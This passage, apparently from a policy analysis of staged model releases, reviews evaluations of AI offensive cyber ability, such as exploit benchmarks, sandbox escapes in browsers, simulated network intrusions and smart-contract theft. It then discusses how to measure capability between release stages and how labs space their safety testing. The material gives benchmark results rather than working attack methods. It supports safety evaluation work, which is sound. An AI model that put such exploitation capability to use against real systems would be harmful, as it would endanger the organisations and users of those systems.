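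These results allow a rough break-even calculation, like Musser's for propaganda. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these V8 flaws. Each Mythos run cost about $204, so its 123 runs cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. If an exploit is worth $10,000, Mythos does much better than break even. Opus 4.7 cost about $30 a run, or $3,600 for 123 runs, and exploited none of the flaws. It would not be worth running by itself for this purpose at any price, although it might still save a skilled person some of the early work.

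Extra time did not make up for the weaker model's lack of ability. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and made almost no further progress, while Mythos was still finding new exploits after two hours. Opus 4.6 seems to have been able to solve a small set of tasks quickly and the rest not at all. The compounding formula fits this pattern poorly because it treats each attempt as an independent chance of success.

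### Whether the jump was foreseeable

In March 2026, a month before it announced Mythos, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "currently far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The statement was accurate, and the word "currently" limited it to that model. But the near-zero exploitation rate did not help predict whether the gap between finding and exploiting flaws would last, which a developer would want to know when deciding on its next release.

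Partial results were more informative. In the ExploitBench table, the weakest models rarely got beyond triggering a flaw, the middle group gained limited control but stopped at the sandbox, and Mythos usually got past it. Someone who had only the weaker models' results could have predicted that the sandbox was the next obstacle, but would still have underestimated Mythos. Opus 4.7 gained limited control on 12 flaws and got past the sandbox on none, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. At that rate, Mythos would have got past the sandbox on about eight of the 35 flaws on which it gained limited control, but it did so on 21.

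This evidence also came too late. Lee and Brumley published their benchmark five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and most earlier security tests scored each attempt only as pass or fail. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos when Anthropic first tested it.

Anthropic tests its own models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash each model causes from tier 1 to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 about 100 times, but tier 3 only once. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model of the same generation, did about as well. Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers and reached tier 5 on ten programs. Because the two 4.6 models had such similar results, comparing them would not have predicted this jump.

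The tests by Xiao and colleagues show the same difference between partial and full success. Of the 18 Firefox flaws, Opus 4.5 could use two to crash the browser, Opus 4.8 could use 11 and Mythos 14, a fairly gradual rise. The number of exploits went from none to two to eight. On 21 Windows flaws, tested without source code, Opus 4.8 crashed the system with 15 and Mythos with 18, but Opus 4.8 never gained full control and Mythos did so eight times. In several runs, Opus 4.8 produced most of the parts of an attack but failed to combine them. The transcripts of those runs would have given a developer better warning than the score of zero alone.

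Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack in simulated company networks. With a fixed budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The average would have reached 32 in about 2030 if it had kept rising in a straight line, or in early 2027 if it had kept growing by the same percentage each month. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to complete the attack.

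The comparison makes the forecasts look slightly worse than they were, because they concern an average run and the first completion is a best case. The best single run before Mythos had completed 22 of the 32 steps, which was a much clearer sign that a full attack was near. AISI also found that giving models ten times the budget increased their progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer should therefore look at the best runs with a generous budget, because an attacker can make many attempts and needs only one to succeed.

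One benchmark, Anthropic's SCONE-bench, showed no jump. It measures how much money a model could steal in simulation by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The latest version uses 12 real thefts that came to light after the models' training data ended. Mythos could have taken $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. That lead is less than a month's growth at the recent rate of progress.

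Revenue on this test had risen exponentially for about a year, so someone following it would have expected a model like Mythos around the time it arrived. But growth had sped up, with revenue doubling every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and every 0.7 months after that. Over five months, revenue grows about 23-fold at the first rate and about 140-fold at the second, so a forecast from the older models would have been far too low. Mythos also exploited all 12 contracts, which leaves later models little room to improve on this set.

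The steady growth on SCONE-bench may be partly due to its unit of measurement. The benchmark credits a model with money for every contract it breaks, and with more money for getting more out of the same flaw, so partial progress counts. On ExploitBench's top tier, only a complete exploit counts. In spring 2026, a developer using SCONE-bench would have seen a continuing trend, while one using ExploitBench's top tier would have seen a jump from zero for the same model.

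*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier jump. The paper tested several models on 15 known flaws in targets such as websites and small software packages, giving them the public descriptions of the flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13, while GPT-3.5 and every open model tested exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one, so finding a flaw was much harder for it than exploiting it. Two years later, exploitation was the difficult part for Opus 4.6, which was working on a browser, a much harder target.

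The 2024 test was small, and zero successes out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%, so the weaker models may have been more capable than they looked. Still, the test showed developers two years in advance that one model generation could bring a change from complete failure to routine success on a set of hacking tasks, though not which generation would do the same for browsers.

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a forecast from ordinary coding scores, like those of Ruan and colleagues, might have shown that hacking ability was rising, but not that it would rise enough for the model to get past a browser's sandbox.

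### The Zero Energy test and the NCSC's warning

A second jump came in autumn 2026, in a test closer to a real intrusion. After Mythos completed AISI's earlier network, AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional research company with many of the defences that experts recommend. Unlike the earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The model's goal was to gain administrator control of the network's most protected part.

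AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results on the Zero Energy cyber test for three OpenAI models released between July and November. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, which suggests a true success rate of at least 76%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

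The two Astra models had indistinguishable pass rates, but the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Once a model has passed a threshold, further improvement makes each attack cheaper, and a developer that recorded only successes would miss that improvement.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's limitations. The network had automatic protection software but no human or AI security staff. It was small and had no real users or cloud services. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A set-up mistake also let the models reach some internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. These limitations made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's, but they matter less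 for comparing models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Other limitations make the results understate what models could do. AISI did not measure how much better a model would do with a person guiding it, and it expects that larger budgets and better tools would also help.

Other tests of the same two generations found a large improvement but no switch from failure to success. The security company Irregular runs models on several sets of hacking tasks. On one set, which uses real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

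| Difficulty of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard tasks, so the difficulty labels were a poor guide to which tasks it would fail. A developer would have been wrong to expect its model to master the easy tasks before it became unsafe on the hard ones. The zeros in the last row resemble GPT-5.6 Sol's zeros on Zero Energy. They show that neither model could do these tasks, but not how close GPT-6 Astra is to doing them.

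Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was only "slightly stronger" than GPT-5.5. A developer who used that gain to predict the next one would have expected another modest improvement.

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC released its statement about a step change in AI's offensive capability. According to KBY Technologies, the agency wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic security standards. It added that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and that such attacks would probably be detectable. It also considered most risk assessments from 2025 or earlier out of date.

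The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that they trail the best models by four to six months. The rise in attacks that the NCSC had reported in November involved cheap models and old weaknesses, so the harm from models like Astra would come on top of that. For the developer of an open model, the record of the strongest hosted models may be a better warning than the record of its own previous release. GLM-5.1 wrote four exploits on ExploitGym, which gave no reason to expect 157, but by May 2026 it was public that Mythos had written that many.

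### A contrast in biology

Models reached expert scores on biology tests before they did in hacking, but there is much less evidence that this made them useful to someone working in a laboratory. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered 22% of the questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly and outscored 94% of the experts.

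*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial of novices that ran in the summer of 2025, after that result. Four of the 77 participants with access to LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

So few people finished that access to models could have done anything from lowering the completion rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six, which would nearly double it. The closest thing to a clear difference was in growing cells, where 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

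The trial would probably still have detected a rise in completion from 7% to 40%, a jump similar to the one in hacking, where Mythos raised the share of Firefox flaws exploited from 6% to 44%. Expert-level answers may have failed to produce such a jump because the novices still had to ask the right questions, recognise good answers and carry them out by hand, whereas in the hacking tests the model did all the work.

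The trial's models are now more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The hacking results are a reason for caution, because Opus 4.6's near-zero success rate was accurate, yet within two months the next model succeeded far more often. Researchers could also rerun that test far sooner than they could repeat a laboratory trial.

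## Why parameter count no longer measures a stage

OpenAI could stage GPT-2's release by size because the four versions differed in little else. They had the same architecture (the design of the network) and the same kind of training on the same 40 gigabytes of web text. Versions with more parameters therefore wrote more believable stories and text that was harder to detect, although parameter count did not show how large each improvement would be.

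Among models trained with the same recipe, larger ones are still more capable. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Alibaba's six Qwen2.5-Coder models from September 2024 score 87, 102, 107, 113, 116 and 119 on it as their size rises from half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

Parameter count is a poor guide to capability across model families. Epoch AI gives Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, a score of 129.0 (uncertainty range 125 to 131). It gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model released in April 2026 with 35 billion parameters, a score of 145.0 (142 to 148). The newer model has less than a tenth of the parameters but scores 16 points higher, which is more than the best models have gained in a typical year since September 2024.

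Even within one model family, a smaller model can be about as capable as a larger one. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, which scores 148.7, and Inkling-Small, which scores 150.2. The ranges around these scores overlap, so the small model is probably not better. A developer that released such a small model first, as the cautious stage, would have released about as much general capability as the larger model had.

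### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly small models were catching up. They trained reference models and worked out how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark scores. A model's density is that number divided by its actual parameter count. For example, a model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 10 billion has a density of 5.

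Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat Mistral 7B, which was almost three times its size and came out four months earlier. OpenAI took about nine months to release the GPT-2 family. If density doubled every 3.3 months over such a period, the best model of a given size at the end would match the best model 6.6 times its size from the start. The trend describes only the best models, and Xiao and colleagues note that the rate varies with the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

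Factual knowledge does not follow this trend. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, that a model can answer only from stored knowledge. If the densing law held for such knowledge, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open models, it rose by about 1.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. Li argues that better training can pack reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but that each fact takes up a minimum amount of space.

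Parameter count is still a rough measure of how much a model knows. It might help predict misuse that depends on obscure facts, such as the quirks of a particular laboratory method, unless the attacker can look those facts up and paste them into the prompt. It is much less useful for predicting exploit writing, which depends more on skill.

Size also affects who can run a model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Still, releasing the smallest model first now gives the largest number of people access to a fairly capable model.

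### What changed besides size

Developers began training small models on far more text. The formula that Xiao and colleagues fitted to their reference models is

loss = *aN*<sup>−*α*</sup> + *bD*<sup>−*β*</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are positive constants. More text shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone, so a small model can catch up with a larger one until its size becomes the main limit. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. A model with 7 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took to learn from 2 trillion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training open models is becoming more data-intensive.

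Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another reason parameter count no longer measures a stage, because the count contains no information about the teacher. Czybik and colleagues used a mild form of distillation in 2026 when they fine-tuned small open models on phishing emails that GPT-4o had generated. The evidence on distillation is mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that smaller models made by distilling or pruning a larger one (pruning removes its less important parameters) usually had lower density than the original. Such a model can still be strong for its size. For example, if a teacher has a density of 4 and its student has a density of 3, the student performs like a reference model three times its size.

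A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its size can mean either its total parameters or its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, so it is either a twelfth or less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1-405B, depending on which count is used. Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in mixture-of-experts models' factual knowledge, and active parameters for 41%. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, and active parameters largely determine how much calculation each token takes.

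Post-training for reasoning can raise a model's capability without adding parameters. OpenAI scaled up pretraining, the first large training run on text, by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers then shifted towards training existing pretrained models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. DeepSeek-R1 came from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and appeared less than a month later. The table gives Epoch AI's scores for that pair and for others that parameter count would not distinguish.

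| What changed | Before or without | After or with | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training on the same base model | DeepSeek-V3: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Post-training for long reasoning, same size | Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025): 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025): 144.8 | 5.7 |
| More computation for each answer | GPT-5.5: 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 3.0 |
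| Update under the same name | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026): 149.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August 2026): 155.2 | 5.9 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the only pair whose uncertainty ranges overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 pro as a version with extended reasoning, and the later Pro models seem to follow the same approach. The Pro version gained 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5, so extra computation may help more as models improve. These gains are averages over many benchmarks, and extra computation can matter more on a particular harmful task. In the attack on AISI's simulated company networks, for example, models given more computation got much further.

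### Candidate replacements

Developers could describe a stage by several other measures, and each has a different gap.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Can outsiders calculate it for an open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Computing used in training, adjusted for better methods | How much capability that computing bought | Only if the developer discloses its training |
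| Epoch Capabilities Index | Average performance on many benchmarks | Particular harmful skills | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task an agent can complete | Skills outside its mostly technical tasks | Yes, at some expense |
| Perplexity | How well the pretrained model predicts text | Post-training, tools and thinking time | Yes, if the base model is public |

Effective compute is the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the method. For example, 10<sup>24</sup> operations with a recipe three times as efficient as an older one count as 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations with the older recipe. The measure works best when developers use their compute in similar ways. Epoch AI points out that pretraining and reasoning training turn compute into capability at different rates, so one total for both can be misleading. The total also excludes compute used when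 the model answers questions.

The Epoch index reflects the effects of reasoning training and extended thinking because it scores what models can do. But it averages over skills, which is a weakness for predicting misuse. GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, a difference well within the uncertainty. Yet on ExploitGym, with defences off, GPT-5.4 wrote more than three times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. A developer that judged two stages equally dangerous because their index scores matched could badly misjudge the risk of hacking.

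METR's time horizon is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. It is easier to interpret than an index, and long tasks with many steps resemble intrusions more than exam questions do. But an intrusion that a person could finish in four hours may be much harder for a model than a four-hour programming job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are also getting harder to measure.

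In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, to give them a shared basis for safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is equal to a model's average loss per token.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model at 0.99 gives the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47%. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity had fallen about seven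 times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Perplexity is continuous, so it can show progress even in a model that fails every test of a harmful skill. Its main defect is that it measures only progress in pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The two models are 27 points apart on Epoch's index.

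On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), lists them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing their training or the test format, and a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

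Kaplan's examples show that loss is unreliable even for ranking models by capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149, so ranking the two by perplexity would put them in the wrong order.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of the gap for open models by calculating the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, the Epoch score rose by 6.9 points a year (plausible range 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models improved. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference, which answers one objection to OpenAI's figures. The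 sample is small, though, and the results changed more when Ivanov looked at a single developer's models.

### Capability has no natural unit

All these measures usually rank models reasonably well. Measuring how far apart two models are is much harder, because general capability has no unit like the metre or the second. Epoch sets the scale of its index by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

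The spacing between index scores also depends on how benchmark scores are assumed to rise with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, assumes an S-shaped curve. On the standard version of that curve, going from 20% to 50%, from 50% to 80% and from 80% to 94% are equal gains in capability, because each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four. On a straight line, the last gain would be less than half as large as either of the others. The benchmark itself doesn't show which spacing is right.

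Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but those hours are not units of capability. Going from 8 hours to 16 adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, which is a strange way to describe a single new model. If we count doublings instead, that step is the same size as the step from 1 hour to 2. Both descriptions fit the same measurements.

The bound on a larger model's misuse depends on whether the distance between models is measured in hours or in doublings of time horizon, because the bound multiplies that distance by the misuse each unit adds. Suppose a developer has released models with time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours and seen 10, 20 and 30 cases of misuse, and its next model has a horizon of 16 hours. Each doubling has added 10 cases, so two more doublings predict 50. Measured in hours, the last step added 5 cases an hour, so 12 more hours predict 90. The developer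 can't tell from its record which forecast is better, because it has released no model in the new range. Neither forecast allows for a threshold above which misuse rises sharply.

The problem is smaller for a specific harmful task, which often has its own units. SCONE-bench counts stolen dollars, ExploitBench supports an estimate of the cost per working exploit, and Musser's model requires only the share of usable drafts. Attackers care about these quantities directly. However, a developer needs a separate measure for each harm it worries about, and may overlook one. A general index is still useful for checking that the models have not changed more than the specific tests suggest.

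### Capability gained after release

Parameter count is also a poor label for a stage because it stays the same while people make the model more capable. Early records showing little misuse may therefore describe a weaker model than the one now in use.

Some of the improvement comes from the developer. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026 and an update on 13 August that scored 5.9 points higher, while the best models typically gain about 4.3 points in that time. Counting incidents involving "V4 Pro" from April to the end of the year would mix evidence about two rather different models. It would also be hard to tell which version was involved in each incident, because people who downloaded the April weights can keep using them.

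Other people can improve the model too. They can fine-tune it, let it spend more computation on each answer, or put it inside a better harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama model about 50% more persuasive by choosing the best of several candidate replies. GPT-5.5 completed its only full exploit on ExploitBench using OpenAI's own coding tool, and the attackers that the NCSC described in November 2026 had new frameworks for running their models.

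Ivanov's 6.9 points a year is a rough estimate of how much newer post-training might add to an old base model. It is probably too high for hobbyists, because it comes from comparing models made by companies with large budgets. A rival company could come closer to that figure, and if it published the result, everyone else would have it too.

Such gains change the inference in the earlier example, in which the usefulness threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Suppose that a model scoring 120 completed its stage without misuse, that any misuse was certain to be detected, and that outsiders then improved the model by 7 points. There is a 9% chance that the threshold lies between 120 and 127, so the model may now be worth misusing even though the record of no misuse was accurate. The next model may also improve after release. If it scores 140 at release and later reaches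 147, the chance that it passes the threshold is 34%, compared with the 25% calculated from its release-day score.

Later evidence can also lower the estimate. If people had used the improved model for long enough, and misuse would certainly have come to light, a period without incidents at 127 would reduce the risk for a model at 140 from 25% to 18%. Only time after the improvement counts, and only if would-be attackers were using the improved version, so a year with no incidents might include just one month of relevant evidence.

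A developer can check for this by retesting the old model with current fine-tuned versions, tools and budgets before deciding on the next release. If the old model now completes attack steps that it failed on release day, the incident record from its first months understates what it can do.

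## How large a step between stages can be

The updating formula gives the risk of a planned release after an uneventful stage. A developer can also run it backwards, by fixing the risk it will accept and working out the largest model it may release. If it accepts a probability of at most *r* that the next model passes the usefulness threshold, the formula rearranges to

*F*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *r* + (1 − *r*) × *d* × *F*(*c*<sub>1</sub>).

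As before, *F* is the developer's prior for where the threshold lies, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the released model and the next one, and *d* is the chance that the developer would have noticed misuse.

In the running example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the first model is at 120. If the developer accepts a 10% risk and is certain to notice misuse, *F*(*c*<sub>2</sub>) can be at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The next model can therefore be at 128 at most, a step of 8 points.

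If the developer has only a 50% chance of noticing misuse, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.19, or a model at 119. The released model is already at 120, so no step is allowed, because there is an 11% chance that this model is past the threshold and the developer missed the misuse. To take any step, the developer needs at least a 56% chance of noticing misuse, which it must reach by getting better at detection or waiting longer. The next table shows the effect of waiting if misuse takes six months on average to be discovered.

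| Months without visible misuse | Chance of having noticed misuse by then | Largest next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | none |
| 6 | 63% | 1.4 points |
| 12 | 86% | 5.6 points |
| 18 | 95% | 7.1 points |
| 24 | 98% | 7.7 points |

Waiting a year instead of six months makes the permitted step four times as large, but a second year adds only about two points.

These limits depend on the prior and on the risk the developer accepts. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 300, the 10% limit allows a step of 18 points if the developer is certain to notice misuse, and 9 points if the chance of noticing it is 50%. A developer worried only about spam might accept a 50% risk, which allows a step of 40 points in the original example. A developer worried about help with a dangerous pathogen might accept only a 1% risk, which allows a step of 0.8 points if the chance of noticing misuse is at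 least 96%.

Small steps do not reduce the chance that some release will eventually pass the threshold. If detection is certain and the limit is 10%, each step can cover a tenth of the remaining range, so a developer needs 14 steps to get from 120 to 180. The chance that one of those releases passes the threshold is 75%, the same as for a single jump. But the first model to pass it will be at most 8 points beyond it, compared with up to 60 after a single jump, and the developer can stop there.

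The 8 points also have to cover any gains outsiders add after release. If fine-tuning and better tools would raise the next model by 7 points within a year, it can be at most 1 point stronger than the old one at release. The step can be larger if the old model has improved by as much and people have used the improved version without any misuse.

### The intervals developers have set

Several companies that keep their best models' weights private have limited how far a model may advance before they repeat their tests for dangerous capabilities. These limits are the closest thing in practice to a rule on step size. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts twelve companies with published safety policies.

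The early policies mostly measured the interval between tests in effective compute. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committed to testing after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

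| Policy | Increase in effective compute between tests | Further tests during a hundredfold increase | Margin left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 6 | not stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 | 1.5 times |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 2 | none |

Anthropic explained its interval by the risk that a model could pass a dangerous level before anyone tested it, since developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a buffer of six times the effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning level just after one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. It would then still need 1.5 times as much effective compute (6/4) to reach the dangerous level.

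Google DeepMind wanted tests that would trigger a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase of a critical level. If models were tested only once per sixfold increase, one that fell just short of triggering the warning at one test could be almost at the critical level by the next. Anthropic suggested that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling, or for a larger buffer.

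Google DeepMind roughly estimates that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI's successive versions of GPT-2 grew by factors of 2.9, 2.2 and 2.0, so each step was equivalent to about one sixfold increase. The step from the largest GPT-2 to GPT-3 was equivalent to between five and seven successive sixfold increases.

The buffers work only if the company knows how far below the dangerous level its warning tests are, and forecasts of this kind are least reliable for single tasks. The buffers also assume that the company can stop if it overshoots. A private developer can halt training and lock down the weights, but the publisher of an open model cannot lock down weights it has already released, so it needs a wider margin. Anthropic noted in its 2023 policy that it might be "difficult or impossible" for models at its next risk level to pass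 the required misuse tests if their weights were public, because people could fine-tune the safeguards away.

All three companies have since relied less on multiples of compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, and the 2026 version centres on Risk Reports, written assessments of the danger from the company's models. Later versions of Google DeepMind's framework use alert thresholds to flag models for assessment. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the latest version also adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger an assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

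OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the doubling rule with tests before any deployment, including publishing weights, that could plausibly reach a dangerous level. It explains that reasoning training lets the company improve models more often and with less new training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the same reason for relying more on automated tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, still has a calendar limit. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, under the framework the company reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

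This change makes sense for open models too. GLM-5.3's gains all came from post-training, so a rule that counted only pretraining compute would not have required a new test of it.

OpenAI's recent proposal on perplexity would bring back fixed steps. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A period without incidents would not be enough. But a limit on pretraining alone would leave much of the step uncontrolled. Ivanov estimates from open models that such a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

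OpenAI has also staged its own training. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale. This too relies on small runs to predict a larger one, but the company can monitor the small runs closely and stop the large one if the prediction proves wrong.

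### Measuring the step on the harmful task

A limit of 8 index points or four times the compute is hard to justify because nobody knows where the usefulness threshold lies on those scales. A developer can sometimes estimate both the threshold and a model's distance from it on the harmful task itself.

In the 20-step attack where each attempt costs $20 and success is worth $1,000, the attacker breaks even at about 82% reliability per step. A released model that completes 75% of steps is below that threshold. If the developer tests the next model on 1,000 steps and it completes 79%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, the new model is probably still below the threshold, though not by much. A model measured at 81% would be too close to call. This comparison would hold even if the new model had gained 15 points on a general index, but only if the steps are independent.

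The smaller model has to succeed at the tasks some of the time already. If a model's success rate on a full attack rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, there is still a 37% chance that a hundred attempts with the new model will all fail. A hundred attempts with each model will usually be enough to show a rise from 40% to 60% on an easier task.

A simple rule based on ExploitBench's tiers of partial success could let the next model succeed at most one tier beyond the released one. If Opus 4.7 were the released model, GPT-5.5 would have passed because it got one tier further in the main test, while Mythos would have failed because it got two tiers further. The rule is crude because it ignores how often a model succeeds and at what cost, but a developer could apply it before release, without waiting for any misuse.

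Developers also use easier tasks to save money. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run more thorough tests only on models that did well. This is risky if the assumed order of difficulty is wrong, as Irregular's was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Biology is less suited to this approach because the most relevant intermediate results come from laboratory trials that take months. Between trials, a developer would have to rely on written tests.

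### Progress outruns small steps

One objection to small steps is that competitors will not wait. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If the scale in the running example were Epoch's, the best models would cover the 8-point step in about seven months. After waiting that long, a developer with the six-month average delay would be allowed a step of only about 2 points.

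Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, which had come out about three months earlier. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview brought more than eight months' worth of progress in two months. At the earlier pace of 13.6 points a year, that is about 9 points, more than the largest permitted step.

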